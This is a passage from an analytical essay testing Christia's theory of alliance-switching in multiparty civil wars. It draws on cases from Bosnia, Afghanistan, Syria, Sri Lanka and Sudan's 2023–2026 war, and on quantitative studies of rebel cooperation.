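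Tito might still have refused an alliance with the Ustashe even if he had cared only about winning. Until 1943, according to Hoare, the rank and file of the Bosnian Partisans was overwhelmingly Serb. Many had joined to escape Ustasha massacres, and an alliance could have driven away more fighters than it brought in. But the victims' memory of the massacres would then be part of the reason for refusing, because it determined how much an alliance was worth.

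But the Chetniks were Serbs too, and some of them made deals with the Ustasha state, so the followers' ethnicity can't by itself explain why some Chetniks made such deals and the Partisans didn't. Chetnik commanders may have been in more danger from the Partisans, or more confident that their men would accept a local arrangement. The Partisans' Communist ideology may also explain the difference. They were trying to win over Serbs, Croats and Muslims by promising a common state, and an alliance with the Ustashe would have made that promise hard to believe.

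This one missing alliance would be stronger evidence if historians could show a moment when it would clearly have helped the Partisans win. But Christia's sentence about impossible alliances is too strong, because ideology and past violence can keep two groups apart for an entire war while both change their relations with others.

### Amnesties and the movement to the Partisans

The Communist leaders knew that they needed Croats and particularly Muslims to take power in Bosnia. Redzic, a historian who had joined the Partisans, credits their victory to their ideological appeal, discipline and success in winning over uncommitted Bosnians, especially Muslims. His own service may have inclined him toward this explanation. Still, the early converts are difficult to explain by power alone, because they joined when the outcome was uncertain.

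The balance shifted sharply toward the Partisans after Italy surrendered in September 1943. They captured large stocks of Italian weapons, and the Chetniks lost their main supplier. The Allies then moved their support from Mihailović to Tito. In August 1944 Tito offered an amnesty to Chetniks and to members of the Croatian and Slovene home guards, the regular or auxiliary troops on the Axis side, if they came over by 15 September. He threatened to put those who stayed on trial. Three days before the deadline, King Peter, in whose name the Chetniks claimed to fight, called on all Yugoslavs to join Tito. The Partisans repeated their offer after the deadline.

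By late 1944 the Partisans had about 650,000 men and women across Yugoslavia, and by April 1945 more than 800,000. Conscription accounts for part of this growth, so the numbers don't show how many people changed sides or why. Jevđević had said of the war in Bosnia that "the masses are fluid and are joining the stronger party," but he was on the losing side and had reason to prefer that explanation to one based on the Partisans' popularity.

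The amnesties dealt with the commitment problem by making an offer to individuals. A Chetnik who accepted could hope to survive, but he would serve under Partisan officers, and his old organization would get no share of power. The Partisans therefore gave up little by taking extra recruits. Riker's reason for keeping a coalition small doesn't apply when newcomers have no claim to a share of the winnings, so the Partisans had no reason to turn them away once they had enough fighters to win.

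An offer that ended a group's independence should appeal much more to ordinary fighters than to their commanders. Refusing it was also risky. In May 1945, as the war ended, the Partisans killed tens of thousands of captured soldiers and civilians from the defeated side, including Ustashe, home guards and Chetniks. Staniland asks why winners sometimes accept defectors and sometimes purge them. Here the timing of a surrender seems to have mattered, since the Partisans needed recruits in the fall of 1944 but not the following May.

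## Evidence from comparisons of many wars

A researcher studying the histories of Afghanistan and Bosnia can decide afterward whether the national or a local balance of power mattered. Comparing many wars makes this harder, because researchers have to use the same measure for every war. It also leaves out a lot of detail. A data set can record how many fighters Wahdat had in 1995, but probably not that they were between two hostile armies in one corner of Kabul.

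### Balanced and one-sided wars

Christia tests her theory on all 53 multiparty wars. She measures how much the alliances in each war changed, which she calls alliance portfolio volatility. She then uses regression, a method that estimates the separate effect of several factors, to relate volatility to two features of each war. The first is whether one party had preponderance, which she calls hegemonic power. The second is whether the main division was ascriptive, meaning that people are born into it, as with ethnicity.

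In her reply to McAllister and colleagues, she says the results support her prediction that groups change allies less often when a government holds most of the power. She also concludes that groups choose allies for the same reasons in ethnic and nonethnic wars.

The first result favors Christia's theory over one based on identity, which gives no reason for alliances to be steadier under a dominant government. It does less to separate her theory from explanations based on money or local quarrels. Both should also cause more switching where power is balanced, because a weak government can't easily stop foreign states from paying armed groups and can't protect anyone from a local enemy. The number of groups may matter too. A war with more groups has more alliances that can change, since three groups can form three pairs and six can form fifteen. If weak governments face more armed groups, their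 wars will look more volatile unless the measure adjusts for the number of groups.

The result also depends on how researchers measure power. Christia's appendix classifies the wars by the manpower of their armed groups, which is one of the few things researchers can estimate for dozens of wars. In Bosnia, a count of troops would miss the Serbs' advantage in tanks.

A sample of 53 wars is also too small to show that identity has no effect. If the main division was ascriptive in half of the wars, a standard test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in volatility only when that difference was large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The test could easily miss smaller effects of ethnicity. MIT News notes that Christia calls in the book for more comprehensive tests.

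Mampilly's missing case, the long war between Sudan's government and the southern rebels, could matter more here than for the overall averages. Suppose 20 of the wars had a dominant party and averaged 0.2 alliance shifts a year. Adding one such war with a full shift every year would raise their average by almost a fifth, to 0.24. Sudan's frequent changes of partner would count against Christia's prediction if the government had preponderance, but would support it if power was balanced.

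In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Mampilly accepts that power helps explain the divisions among the southern rebels. But Pischedda writes that a faction split from the main rebel movement in 1991 and aligned with the government. The government then had significant successes on the battlefield. The split therefore came before at least part of the change in power, so a test of this explanation needs dates precise enough to tell which came first.

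Christia's data on splits raise a different problem. Her appendix lists the groups that split, with their characteristics, and the groups that had an internal takeover. In her reply to critics, she says battlefield losses consistently drive fragmentation. She has a good argument for looking at losses. Anything that stays the same throughout a war, such as how divided a community was beforehand, can't explain why a group splits in one year rather than another. But almost every group in a long war loses battles at some point, so showing that losses cause splits requires comparing the groups that split with groups that lost as much and held together, as the Taliban did after their defeat in Kabul in 1995.

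### Groups that change sides with the government

For *The Grass Is Always Greener?*, Otto built the History of Armed Actors Dataset, which records when and where armed groups switched between fighting for and against a government from 1989 to 2007. She thought a group needs cohesion as well as a motive to switch, so she expected more switching when many other groups had the same alignment, when the state was weak, and when the group had splintered from another. She found that both incentives and capacity affect switching.

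The prediction about crowded sides resembles Riker's argument but differs from it, because under Gamson's rule a group's share depends on its partners' total power, not on how many partners there are. Suppose a militia has 5 units of power and the government's side, including the militia, has 60. The militia can expect a twelfth of the gains, whether the other 55 units belong to two partners or to ten. Its share falls only if new partners add to the total. If they raise it to 80, the militia's share drops to a sixteenth.

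Groups on crowded sides may also switch for reasons unrelated to how the winners would divide the gains from victory. Militias on the same side may compete for weapons, recruits and roads. Or a side may be crowded because groups in that war change sides easily, in which case the number of allies is partly a result of switching.

One could separate these explanations by looking at which side was winning. Riker's reason for leaving applies to a side that can win without some of its members, while competition for supplies should also drive groups out of losing sides. Counting the groups on each side can't distinguish the two explanations without a measure of whether that side was strong enough to win.

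The expected effect of a weak state fits Christia's theory better, because a weak government is less likely to have preponderance. It also fits the idea that weak governments can't punish groups that leave them.

Christia treats a split mainly as a sign that a group is losing power. Otto adds that the faction that leaves should be more homogeneous than the group it left, so its members can more easily agree to change sides. The Tamil Tigers' eastern commander did align his faction with the government after he broke away, although many of his fighters then deserted him. A new faction may also switch because it needs protection from the group it has just left, which often only the government can provide, and this reason applies whether or not the faction is cohesive.

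### Shared ideology and shared ethnicity

Most work on alliances since Christia's book examines which rebels cooperate with each other and leaves out the government. Such cooperation is common but usually informal. *Networks of Cooperation* (Gade, Gabbay and colleagues, 2019) cites a count by Akcinaroglu in which 181 of 345 groups in civil wars between 1946 and 2008 had cooperated with another group while fighting the government. Formal alliances made up only 17.6 percent of the cooperation.

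Balcells, Chen and Pischedda (2022), in *Do Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, listed every pair of rebel groups that fought the same government in the same year from 1946 to 2015. They found 665 pairs in 51 countries. Each pair appears once for every year both groups were fighting, which gives 2,496 observations. They counted a pair as informally allied if the two groups fought together or shared resources such as weapons, training or intelligence, and as formally allied if the groups had publicly announced a named alliance.

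In this study, two groups share an ideology if both are Marxist or both are Islamist, and share an ethnic constituency if they claim to fight for the same ethnic group. The model controls for other differences between the wars, including the number of rebel groups, the size of the government's army, national income and terrain. The estimated probability of an alliance in a given year is 24 percent for groups without a shared ideology and 40 percent for groups with one. A shared ethnic constituency adds about 7 percentage points, but this estimate isn't statistically significant.

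Shared ideology raises the probability of a formal alliance by about 10 percentage points and of an informal one by about 5. Shared ethnicity raises only the probability of an informal alliance.

Balcells and colleagues think ethnicity has a weaker effect because it encourages both cooperation and conflict. Groups from the same community often want similar things, which makes cooperation easier. But people tend to support whoever fights for their ethnic group, so each group may also hope to defeat the other and absorb its supporters, as Pischedda had suggested in his criticism of Christia. In a 2020 book, Pischedda found that rebel groups of the same ethnicity were more likely to go to war with each other, while a shared ideology made no difference.

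The study's example is Eritrea, where the two fronts cooperated in the late 1970s, when the Ethiopian government was attacking them and their own population wanted them to unite. In 1980 the stronger front used a lull in government operations to crush the weaker one. The timing and the choice of victim depended on power, much as Christia would expect, but the betrayal came long before victory.

Christia could object that shared ideology results from alliances rather than causing them. Balcells and colleagues describe how Boko Haram, the Nigerian Islamist group, made its propaganda more like that of the Islamic State before joining it. To limit this problem, they used the broad categories of Marxist and Islamist, because a group can't easily change its broad ideology to please a partner. Their main results also held when they divided Marxists into four types and Islamists into five.

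Most of the observations of Islamist pairs behind this finding are from Afghanistan. Syria contributes few because the underlying data combine most of its rebels into a single category. The sample also covers only groups that were fighting the same government. Once Rabbani was president, his party's war with Hekmatyar should fall outside the sample, although both men wanted an Islamic state. The sample can therefore show that ideology helps rebels cooperate against a government, but not that it keeps them together after the government falls, when Christia's commitment problem is most severe.

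Ideology may also affect alliances partly by changing how much power a group would gain or lose from them. The Moro National Liberation Front, a Muslim separatist movement in the Philippines, at first avoided working with communist rebels because it risked losing supporters at home and sponsors in the Muslim world. A leader who cared only about strength could have made the same choice, just as Tito might have refused the Ustashe.

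### How much did relative strength matter?

As a further check, Balcells and colleagues added a measure of unequal strength from Fjelde and Nilsson's 2012 study of violence between rebel groups. It had no significant effect on alliances, and the results for ideology changed little.

This is weak evidence against Christia, because the measure is crude. A pair counts as unequal if one group has at least two-thirds of all the rebel fighters in the war. If one group has 60 percent of the fighters and another has 1 percent, the pair counts as balanced, although the smaller group has good reason to fear the larger one. The measure also ignores the government's strength, which determines how many rebels it takes to win.

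Another of their checks fits a theory of balancing slightly better. They tested whether governments were preventing alliances between rebels of the same ethnicity by threatening the rebels or buying them off. If so, such alliances should be rarer against stronger governments, but they were, if anything, more common. Groups may overcome their distrust when a powerful enemy threatens them both.

### Hundreds of groups in Syria

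Syria allows a closer test because its rebels had many possible partners. Gade and colleagues collected more than 9,000 claims of attacks by over 220 groups, from the start of the war to mid-2015. They treated two groups as cooperating if the groups claimed a joint operation. They measured each group's power by its size and took information about foreign sponsors from secondary sources.

The researchers compared groups' ideologies on three points instead of sorting the groups into a few broad categories. The points were whom each group saw as the enemy, what kind of state it wanted, and where it thought that state's borders should be. For example, two groups might both fight the army, one because the army served a dictator and the other because the soldiers belonged to a rival sect. The two groups could attack a base together but would disagree about whether to attack civilians of that sect.

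Ordinary regression treats each pair of groups separately, as if a group's alliance with one partner had no bearing on its choice of others. Gade and colleagues used a network model that allows for some groups being more cooperative than others and for allies tending to share other allies. Groups with similar ideologies cooperated more. The evidence that groups of similar size also did so was inconsistent.

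Claims of joint attacks are a good record of the cooperation that groups were willing to publicize. If a group loses support by working with an unpopular partner, it may keep the cooperation quiet. Similar groups would then appear to cooperate more often, relative to dissimilar ones, than they really did.

In *Fratricide in Rebel Movements*, Gade, Hafez and Gabbay (2019) found that Syrian rebel groups were more likely to fight each other if their ideologies were far apart or if they differed greatly in size. This evidence doesn't depend on groups announcing their alliances. The finding on size supports the idea that a much stronger neighbor is dangerous, but it doesn't show who started the fighting. A strong group may have attacked a weak one because it was an easy target, or a weak group may have resisted a strong one's demands.

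An earlier alliance in Syria also fits Christia's theory poorly. According to *Who Joins and Who Fights?*, the mostly secular Free Syrian Army units united under a Supreme Military Council in December 2012, after pressure from Saudi Arabia and Qatar. An Islamist coalition aligned with the council and became the most effective fighting force of that period. A year later, most of the coalition's members joined a new Islamic Front, which stopped cooperating with the council. The most effective fighters thus left to join other Islamists while Bashar al-Assad was still in power, whereas Christia's argument would suggest that the weaker partner leaves out of fear of the stronger one.

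### Conflicting results on foreign sponsors

The studies disagree most clearly about foreign sponsors. The table compares the studies' results. A dash means the factor was not one of the study's main tests.

| Study | Comparison | Relative power | Ideology or ethnicity | Shared sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christia | Alliance shifts in 53 wars | Fewer shifts under preponderance | Same logic in ethnic and nonethnic wars | – |
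| Balcells and colleagues | Alliances in 665 rebel pairs | No significant effect | Ideology has a clear effect, ethnicity a weaker one | More alliances |
| Gade and colleagues | Joint attacks by Syrian rebels | Some evidence that equals cooperate | More cooperation among similar groups | No support |
| Gade and colleagues | Infighting among Syrian rebels | More infighting between unequal groups | More infighting between dissimilar groups | No support |

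Popovic argues that a shared state sponsor encourages rebels to ally, and the results of Balcells and colleagues are consistent with this. But their data on sponsors cover only 1975 to 2009, so they exclude the Syrian war.

A sponsor could tell its clients to cooperate, or it could make their promises to each other more believable by threatening to cut off whoever breaks them. Bapat and Bond made the second argument in 2012, and it addresses the commitment problem directly. Either way, the sponsor has to care whether its clients cooperate and be able to punish them if they don't. In Syria, groups could often look for another sponsor, which may be why sharing one made little difference there. But the two Syrian studies cover only one war, so they don't overturn a pattern found across many.

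Shared ideology has the most consistent support. Blair and colleagues, whom Balcells and colleagues cite, found in 2021 that militant groups with a common ideology were more likely to keep cooperating under government repression. This seriously challenges Christia's claim that ideology only serves to justify alliances. It challenges her claim about timing less, because a group's broad ideology changes slowly and can't easily explain why the group leaves an ally in a particular month. Ideology may limit the choice of partners while changes in power determine when groups leave them.

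### Why pairs can't reveal the smallest winning coalition

Gade and colleagues object that the theory of minimum winning coalitions does not predict who allies with whom, beyond the need to balance. That is a fair criticism of Christia's version. The mathematical version predicts specific partners, but only if one knows how strong every party is, including the government.

Data on pairs of rebel groups can't test that version, as a small example shows. Three rebel groups have powers of 4, 5 and 6, the government's power varies, and a coalition needs more than half of the total power to win.

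| Government's power | Total power | Minimum winning coalition | Its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | Rebels 4 and 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 18 | Rebels 4 and 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 23 | Rebel 4 and the government | 12 |

The predicted alliance changes from row to row even though the three rebel groups stay the same, so a study that compares only the rebels' sizes can't explain the change. Adding the government's strength to an ordinary regression doesn't help much, because it raises or lowers the chance of an alliance for all pairs in a war together. To make one pair more likely to ally and another less likely, the model must also let the effect of the government's strength depend on each group's size. A sample of rebel pairs would also miss the alliance in the last row, where the predicted partner is the government.

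If a researcher estimated the government's power at 3 when it was 2, the theory would appear to fail even if the rebels had behaved exactly as it predicts. Estimates of rebel strength usually have much larger errors than this.

Studying whole coalitions is harder than studying pairs because there are so many more of them. Ten groups can form 45 pairs but 1,013 coalitions of two or more. *Who Joins and Who Fights?* is unusual in studying whole coalitions. In its model, a coalition forms only if all its members agree to it. Members expect either to divide the gains equally or to fight over them afterward, in which case the stronger members get more.

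In the model, groups can also be stronger together than the sum of their separate forces. Two rebel groups in different regions can open a second front, for example, while two in the same valley may add little to each other's strength. The study finds that groups are more likely to keep cooperating when they complement each other in this way and their other possible partners don't. So a group may choose a larger partner because of its location, even if a smaller one would have been enough judging by size alone.

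Even a complete list of coalitions would leave out those that were proposed but never formed. Before Wahdat allied with Massoud and Dostum in 1992, it had sent out fifty delegations to look for partners. Data on alliances would include the final agreement, but not what the delegations offered or who turned them down. Without that information, researchers can't tell whether the members of a small coalition wanted no other partners or couldn't find any.

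The fall of Assad shows how much the purpose of a coalition can change. Schwab's *Armed Group Constellations in Multiparty Civil Wars* describes how Hayat Tahrir al-Sham led several other large rebel groups in an operation in late November 2024, although many of Syria's rebels had often fought each other. The operation began as a limited response to government bombardment and ended with the overthrow of the regime. If the partners expected only a limited operation, they can't have chosen each other as the smallest group able to take over the country. A data set that recorded only the members and the outcome would make it look as if they had formed a winning coalition from the start.

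## Money, local rivals, outside sponsors and loyalty as reasons to switch or stay

A data set can show that an armed group changed sides without showing what the new side gave it. Seymour studied this question by comparing factions in Sudan's southern war and in Darfur, the country's western region, some of which went over to the government while others kept fighting it. He argues that in weak states, where little prevents groups from switching sides, they defect for material gain or to get military help in local struggles.

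Comparing factions within Sudan avoids some of the differences between the 53 wars in Christia's sample, because all the factions dealt with the same state. But Sudan may be an extreme case. Its governments have long armed local militias in place of regular troops, so militia leaders there are used to bargaining over their services.

### What money and local rivalry predict

If money matters most, a group should switch when someone outbids its current patron, even if the balance of power hasn't changed. It also shouldn't mind joining a coalition larger than necessary, as long as the payments continue. If local rivalry matters most, a group should side with whoever is fighting its neighbor, and two feuding neighbors should end up on opposite sides. None of these predictions follows from the coalition-size argument, which is about how the allies would share power after a victory.

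The career of Minni Minawi, a Darfur rebel leader, looks more like bargaining over rewards than a search for the smallest winning coalition. In May 2006 he signed a peace agreement that other rebel leaders rejected, and he became a senior assistant to the president. His men then fought rebels who hadn't signed. He lost the post in 2010 and was fighting the government again by the end of the year. The government was stronger both when he joined it and when he left, so relative power doesn't explain either move well.

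Africa in Fact, a journal on African politics, describes a market for loyalty in which a new bidder, such as a neighboring government or a foreign donor, raises the price. Success in battle should affect the price too. Suppose a commander values his share of a victory at $5 million. His side has a 60 percent chance of winning, so staying is worth $3 million to him. The enemy promises him the same share but has only a 40 percent chance of winning, and he thinks there is a 50 percent chance it would break its promise, so switching is worth $1 million. The enemy must therefore pay him more than $2 million in advance. If the two sides' chances are reversed, staying is worth $2 million and switching $1.5 million, so any advance payment above $500,000 is enough.

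In this example the commander switches sides because of the payment, but the balance of power determines how large it has to be. Paying him in advance also avoids part of the commitment problem, since he keeps the money even if his new allies never give him the post they promised.

### Changes of side in Sudan since 2023

Sudan's army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been at war since April 2023 with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary organization under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo. The two men carried out a coup together in 2021 but fell out over plans to merge the RSF into the army. Most RSF fighters come from Arab tribes in western Sudan. Both sides also have allied militias.

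Commanders and soldiers have moved in both directions between the army and the RSF. In July 2023 the RSF claimed that 542 officers and soldiers from an army division in East Darfur had joined it, according to Dabanga's *RSF claims hundreds of army troops joined its ranks in East Darfur* (2023). The table lists the main later moves. Its third column is a rough judgment because each side was usually advancing somewhere.

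| Date | Move | Side gaining ground | What the new side gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Abu Aqla Keikal, army to RSF | RSF | Command of RSF forces in Gezira State |
| October 2024 | Keikal, RSF to army | Army, for about a month | Standing as a general, with his own force |
| April 2026 | Al-Nour Al-Goba, RSF to army | Neither clearly | A vehicle, an amnesty and reportedly up to $2.5 million |
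| May 2026 | Ali Rizq-Allah (Safana), RSF to army | Neither clearly | An army rank and reportedly $800,000 to $2.5 million |
| August 2026 | 21 commanders and 270 fighters, RSF to army | Army, in Kordofan | Not known |
| November 2026 | Several senior commanders, RSF to army | Army, in Kordofan | Not known |

Keikal led the Sudan Shield Forces, a militia from central Sudan that the army had set up partly as a counterweight to the RSF. Estimates of its size range from 35,000 to 75,000 fighters. With his help, the RSF took Gezira State, south of the capital, in December 2023 against little resistance. According to TIMEP's *Sudan War*, there is no clear explanation for his two switches, but observers think he goes with whichever side seems to have the advantage.

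That fits his first move better than his second. By October 2024 the army had been advancing for only a few weeks, according to ACLED, which records violent events in conflicts, and the RSF still held Gezira and parts of the capital. The army retook Gezira's main city in January 2025 and Khartoum in March, with important help from Keikal. He may have foreseen the army's recovery, but he also contributed to it. Christia's theory requires that a group joining the weaker side be able to decide a close contest, and a militia of that size can. But nothing suggests that Keikal cared how many partners he had.

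Al-Goba and Safana left the RSF when it was not obviously losing. It had captured El Fasher, the army's last foothold in Darfur, in October 2025. It still controlled all of Darfur and parts of neighboring Kordofan the following May, according to The National's *Army stings and monetary incentives behind RSF defections in Sudan* (2026). AP's *A top paramilitary commander defects to Sudan's military* reported that Burhan welcomed Al-Goba in person in April. Safana announced his departure in a video on 11 May. He reached Khartoum four days later and said he would fight alongside the army, according to Sudan Tribune's *RSF smuggled family of defected commander Savana from Saudi Arabia to Nyala* (2026).

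The army began gaining ground in Kordofan only in July (The New Arab, *Senior RSF commander defects to Sudanese army as offensive advances*). In August, local authorities reported that two RSF units had defected to the army with 37 combat vehicles (Abdel Rahim and Demir, *Sudan says 21 RSF commanders, 270 fighters defect to army*, 2026). By late November, senior commanders were switching sides almost every week (ABC News, *Tide shifts in Sudan’s war as commanders defect from a notorious militia*, 2026). The later defectors may have been responding to the army's success, but Al-Goba and Safana can't have been, because they switched sides before it.

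### Why Al-Goba and Safana left

Al-Goba commanded five RSF units in North Darfur and played a large part in capturing El Fasher. The New Arab's *Loot, land, and loyalty* (2026) reports that many expected him to become the top commander there as a result. The RSF instead chose a man from the Mahariya, Dagalo's clan. Weeks later, the RSF attacked the guesthouse of Musa Hilal, a leader of the Mahamid clan and an old rival of Dagalo's. A Sudanese journalist told the outlet that Al-Goba really wanted more power, and that the attack gave him a pretext to leave in the name of tribal loyalty.

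Clan rivalry explains this well only if Al-Goba was not Mahariya himself. ACLED's *How is RSF infighting reshaping the war in Sudan?* calls both him and Safana Mahamid, and The New Arab also describes Al-Goba as Mahamid. ADF, a US military magazine, calls both men Mahariya in *In Sudan, RSF Defections Embolden SAF* (2026). Al-Goba was more likely Mahamid, because he had served under Hilal in earlier conflicts and the army used Hilal to negotiate with him.

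Rivalry does less to explain the timing of Safana's choices. The RSF arrested him and Hilal in 2017, when the two men refused to hand over their weapons, and he stayed in prison until the war, when he joined the RSF. If old grudges decided whom commanders fought for, he should have joined the army in 2023. The New Arab attributes his decision to join the RSF to close tribal ties, and his later decision to leave to its refusal to give him a high enough rank.

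ACLED finds a broader economic cause for the infighting among the RSF's allies. The RSF had held its militias together by letting them profit from the war. After it lost Khartoum and central Sudan, it had fewer resources to share in Darfur and Kordofan, so local commanders began fighting over them. The infighting peaked in June 2025, after those losses, and began rising again in October, after the RSF had taken control of Darfur.

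The second rise resembles the commitment problem, although it happened after a regional victory rather than at the end of the war. Al-Goba had helped the RSF take El Fasher, but its leaders gave the reward to someone else once they no longer needed him for that. This supports Christia's claim that weaker partners have reason to fear shared success. Al-Goba joined an army that already had many partners, so his move doesn't support the idea that groups look for the smallest winning coalition.

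The Joint Forces, an alliance of former Darfur rebels, were among those partners and had fought both men at El Fasher. Suleiman Baldo of the Sudan Transparency Policy Tracker told The New Arab that they were unhappy to see the army treat Al-Goba as a hero. We would expect from Riker's argument that partners would resist newcomers who want a share of the gains, and The New Arab also reported that some militias may fear losing influence. But the Joint Forces were angry largely about atrocities, which would have been just as serious if the newcomers had not wanted a share.

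The evidence that commanders switched sides for money is suggestive but not firm. The National's sources say that army intelligence used money to lure commanders away. Ayin's *Sudan*, an article from November 2026, repeats a report by the newsletter Africa Intelligence that Saudi money was decisive in Safana's defection. The upper estimate of his payment is about three times the lower one. Even an exact figure wouldn't show that he left because of the money, since the army might have paid him even if he had already decided to go. No one has confirmed that the November defectors received Saudi payments, and they may have needed less money to switch if the army's success had already made joining it more attractive.

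### How the two sides make switching easier or harder

Seymour's argument depends on few obstacles to switching sides, and in Sudan some obstacles were low from the start. Army and RSF officers had served together in Darfur and Yemen, and The National's experts think these ties helped persuade RSF generals to leave. A commander may trust a former colleague's promise more than a stranger's. Burhan also announced an amnesty for RSF deserters within days of the war's start, although Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* reports that researchers could not confirm that the army had formally granted one to Al-Goba or Safana.

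The RSF has tried to make leaving more dangerous. After Keikal left in October 2024, its fighters attacked his home area and targeted his tribe, the Shukriya. TIMEP reports that about 1,000 people died in a week across 50 villages. A military tribunal sentenced Al-Goba to death in his absence. In May 2026 a drone strike that many blamed on the RSF killed at least 17 of Keikal's relatives, according to The National's *Senior RSF commander switches sides in Sudan's civil war* (2026). Safana's relatives told Sudan Tribune that RSF leaders had moved his wife and children from Saudi Arabia to Nyala, which the RSF controls.

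Such reprisals can keep a commander on a side he expects to lose. They also force him to plan any departure secretly, which makes it hard to detect in advance. Safana reportedly told his superiors that he was going to the front in Kordofan and then headed for Khartoum.

### Sponsors with aims of their own

An outside sponsor can pay for a switch, or cause one by ending its support. This explanation predicts that a group will change sides when its sponsor changes policy, even if nothing has happened at the front. Dostum's revolt in 1992, after Moscow had stopped supporting the Afghan communists, is an example. Relative power still matters, because losing a sponsor weakens a government and its allies can foresee this.

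DW, the German broadcaster, lists Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Eritrea among the supporters of Sudan's army, and the United Arab Emirates among the states believed to support the RSF. The Emirates deny giving military aid. Ayin suggests that Saudi Arabia may want RSF defectors to fight in another country. From 2015 to 2023 Saudi Arabia hired RSF troops, as many as 40,000 at the peak, to fight the Houthis in Yemen, and the Houthis have been advancing again. In November 2026 Keikal said that several of his battalions would go abroad, and analysts assume they are going to Yemen.

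If so, a sponsor would be helping to build the army's coalition while taking soldiers out of it in the middle of the war. The coalition-size argument cannot explain this, because it assumes that partners join to win the war they are in. The soldiers' departure could still benefit the army if Saudi Arabia gives it more in return than those battalions are worth at home.

Outside sponsors can't always keep an armed group together. Whatever support the Emirates gave the RSF didn't stop Al-Goba from leaving, but it may have kept the RSF strong enough to survive the departures. Africa Confidential's *Defections test the family running the RSF* (2026) judged in early November that talk of the RSF's imminent collapse was exaggerated.

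### Fighting for control of one's own camp

Rebels who face a much stronger government sometimes fight each other without changing sides. Algeria's National Liberation Front fought rival rebels in the 1950s, as did the stronger of the two Eritrean fronts in 1980. In 1986 the Tamil Tigers destroyed a rival Tamil movement, the Tamil Eelam Liberation Organization, within weeks and then attacked others.

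Pischedda suggested in his criticism of Christia that such groups may be trying to dominate their own camp. A movement that eliminates its rivals will also be the only one left to negotiate with if the government agrees to talks. In work that Schulhofer-Wohl summarizes, Pischedda argues that a much stronger group may attack because it sees a chance of quick victory, while a group that expects to become weaker may attack before that happens. Relative power therefore still matters, but relative to other rebels rather than to the government.

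Schulhofer-Wohl argues that groups on the same side fight each other when their political aims are incompatible and their common enemy does not currently threaten their survival. When the enemy is dangerous they need each other, so they cooperate or at least leave each other alone. He tested this in Syria from March 2011 to August 2013, using detailed data on deaths to estimate how threatened the rebels were in five provinces, four of which had seen fighting between rebels. The results supported the theory.

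Christia also expects allies to fall out when they need each other less, but she connects this to approaching victory. In Schulhofer-Wohl's theory, a local lull is enough. Eritrea fits this theory because the stronger front attacked when government operations had eased. The infighting in Darfur after the RSF had driven out the army fits too. Algeria is harder to explain this way, because France had a large army there while the Front was fighting its rival. Some of that struggle took place among Algerian workers in France, where the army wasn't hunting guerrillas, but much of it was in Algeria.

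Material gain also plays a part in these fights. Between 1989 and 2007, rebels were more likely to fight each other in drug-growing areas. They were also more likely to fight each other if they held territory beyond the government's reach, where a lull is most likely.

### The southern Sudanese split of 1991

The Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA), the main southern rebel force, lost its most important sponsor in May 1991, when rebels overthrew Ethiopia's government and the SPLA had to leave its bases there. In August two senior commanders, Riek Machar and Lam Akol, announced that they had removed the SPLA's leader, John Garang. Garang kept control of most of the army, so the attempted takeover became a split. Machar's faction then accepted weapons from the Khartoum government.

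The loss of Ethiopia's support had weakened the SPLA before it split. The sequence therefore supports Christia's argument more than it seems to if one starts with the government's later victories. But the split also reflected an older dispute about Garang's control of the movement, and the loss of the bases may only have given his opponents an opportunity to act.

Ideology can't explain the alliance that followed. Machar's faction demanded independence for the south, while Garang officially wanted a reformed and united Sudan. Khartoum opposed independence even more firmly than Garang did. But Khartoum could arm Machar against Garang, which is the kind of help in a local struggle that Seymour describes.

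Khartoum was a risky partner, however. In 1997 Machar signed an agreement that promised the south a vote on its future. But the government also armed Paulino Matip, another commander from Machar's people, the Nuer, and Matip and Machar fought for control of an oil-producing area. The vote never took place under that agreement, and Machar went back to the SPLA in 2002. His experience supports Christia's warning about strong partners, but it also shows that a leader may accept the risk for years if a closer enemy worries him more.

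### Followers who refuse

A leader who wants to switch also has to consider who will come with him. In March 2004 Vinayagamoorthy Muralitharan, known as Karuna, broke with the Tamil Tigers and claimed the loyalty of several thousand fighters in eastern Sri Lanka. The Tigers attacked in April, and his force collapsed within days. He sent many of his fighters home, went into hiding, and later worked with the army.

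Karuna had overestimated how much power he could take with him, but the government still benefited. The Tigers lost the fighters who went home, and Karuna knew how his old organization worked. The army took control of the east by 2007 and defeated the Tigers in 2009. When judging a switch, it therefore helps to count the old side's losses and the new side's gains separately.

The timing only partly fits Christia's account of splits. The Tigers and the government had agreed to a ceasefire in 2002, so Karuna didn't leave right after a military defeat. The heavy eastern casualties that Mampilly describes had built up over earlier years. The ceasefire also meant that the government was not threatening the Tigers' survival, and Schulhofer-Wohl expects groups with a common enemy to turn on each other when that enemy doesn't threaten their survival.

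The RSF understands that followers can deter a commander from switching sides. Geeska's *Inside RSF's unraveling* reports that after Safana left, the RSF released a video of soldiers who it said had refused to go with him. A journalist who studies the RSF's tribal politics told The New Arab that it is forming new units with men from different regions and tribes. A commander who leaves a mixed unit can't count on family and clan ties to bring his soldiers with him.

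Followers can also limit what an alliance does while it lasts. In February 2025 the RSF formed a political alliance with a rebel movement whose fighters come mostly from the Nuba people of South Kordofan. According to ACLED, some of these fighters refused to attack Dilling and Habila, two mainly Nuba towns, and in January 2026 the two groups fought after accusing each other of betrayal. The alliance could therefore do less in that area than the groups' combined strength would have suggested.

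### Who deserts and who stays

In the Colombian survey by Oppenheim and colleagues, fighters who joined for ideological reasons tended to stay unless their group strayed from its principles. A commander may therefore be unlikely to lose such fighters to bribes, but he might lose them by changing his policy. They could see an alliance with an old enemy, for example, as a betrayal of the cause.

Fighters who had joined for economic reasons responded differently. Political instruction by the group made them less likely to demobilize or join the paramilitaries, and opportunities for looting made them less likely to defect. The looting result resembles ACLED's account of the RSF, whose militias grew restless as the loot ran out. The evidence is very different, though, because the Colombian survey relies on reasons individuals gave once they had left or were in custody, while ACLED infers the motives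 of whole militias from where they fight.

The survey also doesn't show how an armed group would respond to an offer made to all its members at once. A commander with thousands of men has to consider how switching sides would affect who wins, while a single deserter can ignore this because he hardly changes the balance of power. Money and personal disappointment may therefore matter more to the deserter, even if the commander cares about them too.

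### Joining the side that fights one's own people

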